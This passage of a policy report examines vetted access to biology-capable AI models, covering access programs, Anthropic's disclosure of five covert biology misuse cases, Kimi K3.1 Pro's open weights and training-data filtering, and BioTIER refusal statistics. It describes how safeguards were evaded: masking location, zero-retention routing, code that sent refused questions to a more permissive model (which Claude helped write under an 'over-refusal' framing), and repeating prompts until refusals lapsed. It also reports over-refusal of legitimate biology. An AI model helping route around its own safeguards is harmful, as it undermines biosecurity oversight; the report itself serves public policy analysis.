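At Anthropic, both tasks come close to what the classifiers are meant to stop, so the group would probably need approval for high-risk use. The virus project is easy to describe, and the university's biosafety committee has presumably approved it already. But if the group later wanted to try the same approach on a related virus, that might well count as a new project, and six-month approvals are poorly suited to research that changes direction every few months. If the university's hospital had insisted on zero data retention, its lawyers would also have to accept the 30-day rule or wait for the replacement.

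OpenAI lists vaccine development as permitted work, and a big university already has background checks and a misconduct office. The application would more likely stall in the university's contracts office. A professor usually can't sign for the whole institution, and the lawyers might object to covering OpenAI's costs, although a state university could be exempt. The university also has to name someone to oversee insider threats. The duty to report a suspected problem within 24 hours is a serious commitment in a department with visiting students and shared computers. If a student lends a friend a password on Friday evening, the university could have to contact OpenAI on Saturday.

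The second applicant is a start-up in Kenya whose two founders are developing a cheap test for the same virus. Their work is less dangerous than the university's, but they would find it harder to get approval.

The two founders could not have used GPT-Rosalind before 11 September. They can now apply, but OpenAI's conditions are designed for an organisation with departments. Two people can't divide duties much, and neither could complain about the other anonymously. One would have to oversee the other. They could truthfully confirm that they had a policy and a named lead, but this would give OpenAI little protection. A promise to cover OpenAI's legal costs is also worth little from a company with no money. OpenAI's older Special Access Program would be no easier to join, since it is for selected institutions that already have an agreement with OpenAI.

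Rosalind Biodefense may be the founders' best chance, because it exists to support tools like a test for an outbreak virus, and OpenAI would pay for the model. The founders would still have to persuade OpenAI that they were trusted developers.

At Anthropic, the founders would need to pass the organisational vetting with no institution behind them. They would also have reason to worry about losing access later, because the June export directive cut off every foreign user of Mythos 5 and Anthropic restored access to approved American organisations first. Planning around the model would be riskier for a company in Nairobi than for a university in Boston, whose government had helped to make it available to scientists.

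Vetting for biology therefore favors large institutions, much as Project Glasswing does. This preference is partly justified because large institutions have better controls, but they also have more people with access who might misuse it. A reviewer could ask a small company for different evidence, such as references from established scientists or a publication record, and allow it a narrower set of tasks.

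### Uptake and researchers' experience

The public evidence on uptake consists mostly of customers' names. At the April launch, OpenAI said it was working with the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research centre. It was also exploring protein design with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The consultancies McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain were helping customers adopt the model, which suggests that OpenAI was mainly targeting large companies.

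In October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described work with six partners. They included the large drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, the smaller firms BigHat Biosciences, Enveda and Generate Biomedicines, and an investor, The Column Group. Anthropic had also started its own drug discovery programs, some of them for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. The partners worked closely with Anthropic's scientists over several months, so their experience is a poor guide to an ordinary applicant's.

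Neither company appears to have published how many life scientists applied, how many it approved or how long applicants waited. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether the programs serve most qualified researchers or only a few well-known partners. Data on rejections by country and size of organisation would be especially useful, because it would show whether applicants like the Kenyan start-up are approved.

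Researchers without approval can easily miss refusals triggered by the safeguards. According to IntuitionLabs, when Fable 5.1 declines a request from a customer's software, the reply carries the standard success code and marks the refusal in a separate field. A laboratory sending thousands of sequences through the model overnight has to check that field, or its software may treat refusals as results.

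It will take much longer to learn whether the programs lead to better medicines. OpenAI puts the usual time from choosing a drug target to US approval at roughly 10 to 15 years. When GPT-Rosalind launched, Axios noted that only a few drugs discovered or designed by AI had reached clinical trials, and that none fully discovered or designed by AI had made it through the last phase of testing before approval.

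## The scientists Anthropic blocked in September 2026

Researchers apply to access programs under their own names. On 10 September 2026, shortly before announcing its program for life scientists, Anthropic published evidence that other biologists had been using its models covertly. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and propaganda. Five cases concerned biology. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published evidence like this before.

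Anthropic called the people working scientists and said it was not claiming that they intended harm. It named no institution or country, because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could endanger them. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, on a case that involved a military institute: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

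None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos. The scientists used weaker Claude models, whose biology safeguards are narrower than Fable's.

### The five cases

| Research | How the users hid | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful | A platform that concealed its users' location and requests | Blocked a grant application, but Claude later helped edit research write-ups |
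| How bird flu adapts to mammals | US servers and an anonymous email account | Kept the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, evade immunity | A reseller's account, shared with more than a dozen other customers | None |
| Venom toxins, as a source of painkillers and other drugs | Got around the regional block | Very little |
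| Redesigned toxins, for a national research program | Got around the regional block, and kept the toxins' names vague in progress reports | Very little |

The chikungunya case began in May, when a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, dual-use work that gives an organism new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination worried Anthropic's staff, so they investigated further even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

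Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. The platform sent their requests through US servers and used a service with zero data retention to hide the contents. Its developers had also built their own fallback, which sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say which model it was or whether it answered.

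The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and Anthropic thought the institution behind the work was credible. Claude helped plan studies, analyse data and edit the results. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers on stronger models block this subject, and Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical. Anthropic is less clear about how far the research had got, describing a plan in its very early phases but also calling the case evidence of active laboratory programs. It based the second claim partly on data labels suggesting that the group probably had samples of the virus.

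In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers allowed this because the application was explicitly about weakening the virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. A user who asked Fable would probably have got much the same draft, since by August its fallback for biology was Opus 5.

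The venom and toxin researchers both worked on state-supported projects and mostly described medical aims. Some of the venom toxins relieve pain and others paralyse, and some are related to substances under export control. The classifier let nearly all of their work proceed because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were specialists working on new compounds.

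Some accounts described the cases as worse than Anthropic did. Gounder wrote that the orthopoxvirus researcher wanted to make the viruses better at evading immune defences, which is nearly the opposite of what the application proposed.

A similar confusion arose over a separate search, in which Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips) described all of them as potentially concerning. Anthropic had written that most were ordinary civilian science and that some had notable dual-use potential, without saying how many. Because the search covered only activity linked to these institutions, it doesn't show how common such work is among permitted users.

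### Detection and bans

The chikungunya request is the only case in which Anthropic clearly explains how it noticed the activity. A classifier flagged the request, and staff then investigated. Anthropic says little about how it found the other cases. In the orthopoxvirus case, it traced the logins to internet addresses that a previously banned group of accounts had also used, but it doesn't say whether this link first drew its attention.

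Anthropic banned the accounts it found and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case, it also worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the users' location, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. Its stated reason for banning the venom and toxin researchers was that they had used Claude from countries it does not serve. A scientist studying crop yields in those countries would have broken the same rule.

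CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had "blocked" the scientists. Anthropic did block their accounts, but Claude had already answered most of the questions in four of the five cases. The bans did not always last. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it had disrupted every operation it described. Yet the operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from new subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

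Claude also wrote much of the code that sent blocked biology questions to more permissive models. The developers had described the task as reducing excessive refusals, a common complaint that a programmer might normally fix. Anthropic was still banning accounts linked to the platform when it published the report.

### Do the cases show that credentials can mislead?

Two people who reviewed the report before its release saw the cases as a warning. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programs at the Pentagon under President Obama, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Volz that AI could let bad actors "hide in plain sight" behind research that seems legitimate.

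Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat program as a historical reason for concern. The program employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. In a similar program, a scientist could have a real post and publication record, answer every question about intent honestly, and still be helping to make a weapon.

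Weber went further than the evidence. Anthropic did not say that any of these scientists was developing weapons, and according to an NBC News report relayed by Common Dreams, the company said it had found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to use its models for nefarious purposes. Weber wants to limit AI tools this capable in biology to trusted researchers and to keep them from researchers in Russia, China and North Korea because, he says, those countries are still developing biological weapons. Such a rule would depend on which government a scientist works under, so no one would have to judge each scientist's intentions.

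Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder that all the pathogens in the report are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement does not mean the research is offensive either, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases that threaten its troops. He said it was impossible to tell from the report whether any of the work was connected to a weapons program. A second expert, who asked to remain anonymous, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers bypassing regional blocks to get the same help as their American and European counterparts.

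Anthropic's investigators could not tell what the chikungunya and bird flu projects were ultimately for, even though they knew that the chikungunya work was planned for a military institute and had thousands of messages from the bird flu researcher. A reviewer with an application form and proof of employment probably could not do much better. But the cases do not prove that credentials mislead, because nobody has shown that any of the scientists had both real credentials and a harmful aim. They also did not test any company's vetting, because the scientists had hidden who they were instead of submitting their credentials for review.

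### Did the monitoring work?

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. One blocked request led the company to a hidden network that served dozens of researchers. But it found the bird flu researcher only after weeks of use, and its classifiers missed most of the toxin and venom work because Anthropic had not designed them to catch it.

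Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone can't separate good uses from bad in highly technical biology. It wants to add checks on accounts and institutions, and to keep enough data to investigate misuse. It also argues that trusted user programs are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. These conclusions suited Anthropic, which was about to launch such a program and whose customers had objected to its 30-day data retention rule. The argument for keeping data is still good, because the chikungunya platform used zero data retention specifically to hide what its users were asking.

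Anthropic's rules almost certainly exclude legitimate researchers. Most of the research efforts in its 30-day search were ordinary science, and Gounder lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the places where the company blocks Claude. A malaria researcher in Tehran has no permitted way to use it, however harmless the work. Anthropic may have good reasons to block a whole country, but the policy applies equally to that researcher and a weapons developer.

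Other critics were concerned less with the scientists' motives than with a company judging them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said AI companies are making value judgements for society without democratic oversight, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. Inglesby objected that Anthropic's efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires companies to assess advanced models for biological risks. He told Bettelheim and Owens (2026) in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called on Congress to ban the use of AI to create biological or nuclear weapons.

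### The missing evidence

Koblentz would want to know what the researchers had published, who funded them and what else their institutions did. He would also look for independent evidence that the country had an active biological weapons program. Outsiders can't check any of this while the institutions and countries remain secret.

Koblentz said the scientists' efforts to avoid Anthropic's controls could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons program, or just a wish to use the best tools available. In at least two of the cases, the evasion is even weaker evidence about the individual scientist, because the chikungunya platform and the reseller's account hid all their users in the same way, whether they were studying a dangerous virus or correcting the English in a paper.

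Concealment from people other than Anthropic would be more revealing. The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports for a national research program. A regional block gives no reason to do that, though worry about rivals stealing unpublished results might. The later chikungunya documents described the changes to the virus as losses of function, although the original application had sought to enhance it. The researchers may have changed their plans or disguised them. The innocent explanation will become more likely if they publish the experiments in full, and much less likely if the published account differs from what they told Claude.

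Combs quotes an X user's complaint that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, even though Anthropic has a good reason to protect the scientists' identities. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report in advance, but that is different from examining the conversations behind it. An independent panel could examine the conversations in confidence and say whether it agreed with Anthropic's account. In the chikungunya case, the government authorities that received Anthropic's findings could also compare them with their own intelligence about the institute.

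## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the release of open weights

Anthropic could ban the scientists it caught because its models run on servers it controls. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, gave up that kind of control over its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, when it published the weights on 4 November 2026.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in two stages. It first offered the model through its own apps and programming interface, starting on 23 October. Moonshot promised in its launch post, the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, to publish the weights by 4 November, so it had set a deadline for the second stage before the public had tried the model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

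K3.1 Pro is Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later phase of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on the results. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Maier (2026) cautions in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot chose the test conditions and took some competitors' scores from elsewhere, so small differences mean little.

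### What publication makes permanent

Anthropic was able to switch Fable 5 off and retrain its classifiers. Moonshot can do the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service, but not with copies running on other people's computers.

One safeguard does remain after the weights are released, because developers can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Users can often remove this safeguard. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused a hacking task. AISI's testers got past the refusals without removing the safeguard, by repeating the request a few times.

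K3.1 Pro is too large to run on a home computer, but a company, government or criminal group that can rent servers could run it. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed.

Honest users also benefit from the permanence of open weights. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to anyone else, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. After the June export directive, a foreign laboratory might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody can switch off.

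### Removing cyberattack material from the training data

Since Moonshot could not control who would use the weights, it tried to limit what the model could do. According to Maier, the company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more post-training. It traced this improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the first broad training and post-training, and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

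It then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these results:

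| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. K3.1 Pro's success rate was still 48 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, compared with 57 points higher for the version that kept the material, so the removal prevented about a sixth of the increase.

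The rest probably came from skills that Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that can read a large program, guess where it might fail and test the guess by running code already has most of what it needs to write an exploit. Anthropic had likewise attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general improvements in programming and reasoning. The cuts also came after K3's initial training, so K3.1 Pro, which builds on K3, presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security.

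An attacker could also restore the missing material by fine-tuning the model. This would be expensive for a model of this size, but the 90.5 percent version gives a rough idea of what could be recovered. When OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it studied this problem by training the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the "High" threshold in its safety policy. Developers of open-weight models should run a test like this because they can't control which version an attacker will use.

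According to Maier, Moonshot wanted to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with open weights, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot did not claim to have made the model harmless, but it argued that open access also helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

An outside test partly supports the claim about the frontier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three simulated corporate networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

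Mythos 5 dates from June, so K3.1 Pro did not advance what AI can do. But Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to approved users, and the public version, Fable, blocks exploit-writing. For attackers without approval, the fair comparison is with the public versions of closed models, including their safeguards, and by that standard K3.1 Pro probably did increase what they could get. Moonshot could answer that DeepSeek's open model scored higher on its own test, although AISI called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level on AISI's networks.

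People who work with open models disagree about how much the models help defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, and his company used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls Delangue's argument overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The slow patching of Glasswing's discoveries supports Papadatos's view, at least for organisations with few programmers.

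### Filtering biology data

Filtering training data may work better in biology, where more of the danger comes from specialised facts. Text about making a virus more harmful makes up a small part of the internet, and a model trained without it can still write good code.

In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models were also substantially resistant to relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after training have rarely survived more than a few dozen such steps.

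Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same month, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. It removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and the model's score on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter cut the model's margin above chance by about a third.

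In January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested a finer method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers of models much larger than those tested.

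The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, however. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters and might work out some of the missing facts from general science. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Current models routinely search the web and read papers, so filtering alone would not stop a determined user from getting capable research help.

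Filtering training data also affects every user. A team developing a vaccine needs much of the virology that a filter would remove, and no access program can restore it to a model that never learned it. A developer releasing open weights can only give the knowledge to everyone or withhold it from everyone except those able to retrain the model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Restricting a closed model gains less time if an equally capable open model appears soon afterwards. Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open models by counting the days from when a closed model first reached a given test score to when an open model matched it.

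*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap with an index that combines many tests. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The gap was therefore 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Both figures are correct, but only the 64-day gap shows how quickly Moonshot caught up.

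The research group Epoch AI used its own index of general ability and found an average gap of four months between open and closed models since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It also estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can, since 2 to the power of 4.4/5.5 is 1.74. If the doubling took only three months, the same gap would mean tasks 2.8 times as long, so the difference in ability can grow even when the gap in months stays constant.

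In July, AISI tested the cybersecurity capabilities of open models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the network attack it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's cybersecurity index, though some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

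| Estimate (2026) | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, average since January | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Both hacking estimates predate the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI's December comparison implies a gap of about five months, counting from the release of Mythos 5 on 9 June. The gap therefore seems somewhat longer in hacking than in general ability, but the tests differ too much for a precise comparison.

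The gap between open and closed models also depends on which closed models are counted, and Raschka counts only those the public could use. Amazon's open model Ergo, released on 1 December, reached the score of Fable 5, released 175 days earlier. But Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview, a model of similar ability, since April, and counting it would probably have added about two months to the gap. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores even earlier with models they kept private.

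Safeguards can make the gap between closed and open models look smaller than it is. Mozilla notes that the index it used scores Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers get them, with a weaker model answering some questions. A vetted user of Mythos would have a larger advantage over users of open models than that comparison suggests.

None of this measures the gap in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. One old comparison, from OpenAI's gpt-oss study, found that even after training aimed at biological threats, the open model did worse than o3, which was then almost four months old.

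### Chinese and US rules on the supply of open weights

Most of the strongest open models come from China, so two rules from the autumn of 2026 could change how many appear and how soon. On 16 October, a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that, under the draft, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or an API.

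The draft treats open releases leniently. It exempts technology that is already public, which would include K3.1 Pro's weights, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the government adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. If Beijing applied the licensing strictly, officials could stop a dangerous release before publication, after which no one could stop it. They could also use licensing to keep the best Chinese models at home for commercial or military reasons.

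To train their models, Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which let them avoid limits on importing the chips. Since 19 November, the US rule has required a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips outside China. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls.

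Chip limits can delay the next model but do not affect those already published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is one, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of it.

In July, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. The ban would have done little to prevent misuse, since criminals would ignore it. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Dario Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated such a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (Amodei, 2026). Mozilla reports that Washington debated the ban and decided against it. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of new models so far does not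 cover open ones.

If the chip rule slows Moonshot and its Chinese rivals, the gap will probably widen, so restricted release could provide more time. But American companies publish weights too. Amazon released Ergo twelve days after the rule took effect, and by Raschka's measure Ergo was only about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

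## The case for giving vetted biomedical researchers less restricted models

Anthropic and OpenAI already give less restricted models to some vetted biologists. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Frontier models speed up biomedical work.
2. The safeguards on public models block the part of that work that matters.
3. Vetting and monitoring keep the added risk low.
4. No safer route gives the same benefit.

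The case for vetted access depends on how much more researchers could do with a less restricted model than with the best one they can use without approval, and on how much more harm a misuser could do with it than with freely available models.

### How much the models speed up research

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). The company asked Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 to design minibinders, small proteins that bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Each model had 48 hours, a long prompt about protein design and up to 12,500 hours of computing time on Nvidia chips. The models worked almost entirely alone, using publicly available specialised design programs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

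Mythos Preview's designs bound to their targets 26.7 percent of the time and Opus 4.8's did so 22.6 percent of the time, compared with a usual rate of 10 to 15 percent. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, its rate rose to 35.1 percent. Across all the runs, the models found binders for 14 of 15 targets. Finding binders for a single target has historically taken a specialist weeks or months.

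These are good results, but the usual rate comes from a public database of other people's projects, which had different targets and budgets. Most of Anthropic's targets were well-studied benchmarks. Minibinders are not a standard type of drug, and Anthropic acknowledges that finding a strong binder is only the first step towards a drug.

The test also suggests that the restricted model added fairly little. Per 1,000 designs, Mythos Preview would produce about 267 binders, Opus 4.8 about 226 and a typical project 100 to 150. Most of the improvement over a typical project was therefore available from Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, provided its safeguards allowed the work. Opus 4.8 even succeeded against TNFα, the target of the arthritis drug Humira, where Mythos Preview failed. Anthropic's November test of binder design also suggested that an exemption from the safeguards may matter more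 to protein designers than access to the strongest model.

Anthropic's chemistry result came from Opus 5, a public model, and needed no exemption. The model calculated the purity of one compound from a laboratory's raw measurements and got 96.4 percent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33 percent. It processed the two sets of data in 23 and 19 minutes, while the laboratory's report took four days. Much of those four days was probably waiting, because the laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on processing for each spectrum of one type.

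In October, Anthropic published further results from its work with six drug development partners. *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reported that Claude Code had helped scientists make components of a cancer therapy 70 percent smaller while increasing cell activity tenfold. Faster document review is useful to a drug company, but it hardly requires looser biology safeguards. The therapy result is closer to the molecular design that Fable blocks, so it is more likely to depend on an exemption.

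Independent evidence is scarce. In a post on Anthropic's website, Luebbert and her team describe asking several AI agents to collect virus sequences from a public database that virologists use for surveillance and designing diagnostic tests. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough. When the team gave the agents a better database search tool, without changing any safeguards, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

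Frontier models speed up some biomedical tasks, but none of the results showing this compare similar research teams with and without a less restricted model, which is the comparison needed to decide who gets access.

### What BioTIER shows about blocking

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, for measuring which biology questions models refuse. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts are divided into three sets according to who should get an answer.

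| Set | Prompts | Typical content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining dangerous live pathogens, evading checks on DNA orders | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | General methods of engineering viruses or measuring pathogens | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

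Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026, giving each model every prompt ten times. Three other models voted on whether each reply contained what the prompt asked for. A model scored well if it refused the 398 prompts in the first two sets, as it should for the general public, and answered the 144 in the third. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Refused, of the 398 it should refuse | Answered, of the 144 it should answer |
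|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% in May, 68.0% in July | About 95% or more |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% in May, 52.3% in July | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% in May, 73.5% in July | About 98% or more |
| gpt-oss 120B (open weights) | 47.1% | About 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open weights) | 5.6% | About 98% or more |

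The scores of Anthropic's stricter models support the premise that safeguards block important work. Sonnet 4.6 answered about 14 of the 398 prompts it should have refused. Even if all 14 were about dual-use research, it would have refused about 135 of the 149 questions that Marshall and colleagues think verified researchers should be able to ask. It also refused about 34 harmless prompts, mostly on subjects close to dangerous ones. Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones more often than other companies' models did, so a virologist could lose help with ideas as well as laboratory methods.

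The premise is weaker for other companies. In July, GPT-5.5 answered nearly half of the prompts it should have refused, so a researcher could have asked it many dual-use questions without applying for special access. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode" among public models. Fable is an exception because it blocks a broader range of work than the benchmark's dual-use set, including designing proteins for ordinary drug targets.

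BioTIER counts refusals but does not grade the answers. It also uses single questions, whereas a research project may involve thousands. The scores change quickly too. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by 28 percentage points within weeks, after Google added a filter outside the model. A laboratory that relies on a public model could therefore lose the model's help halfway through a project, even if its own work had not changed.

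Developers have begun to use the benchmark. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for all 542 prompts and notes that they measure refusals under a policy for general users, so the total score is a poor test of an access program. If a developer followed Marshall and colleagues' advice and let a verified virologist get answers to the 149 dual-use questions, the virologist's version of the model would score worse. Developers could instead publish a separate score for approved users, showing how many dual-use questions the model answers and whether it still refuses the most dangerous ones.

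Marshall and colleagues would keep some biology safeguards. They would keep the most dangerous set closed even to verified researchers, and let developers add limits on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that governments regulate most strictly. Anthropic's approval for high-risk projects removes the biology blocks for the project, which seems to go further.

### Vetting under the NTI framework

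The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has published one of the most detailed proposals for vetting, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). Under the framework, the checks on users depend on how risky a tool is and how much of it they receive. The framework is for models trained on biological data, such as programs that design proteins, rather than general models like Claude.

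| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein interacts with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learns from many kinds of protein or genome, without laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene therapy viruses that escape existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
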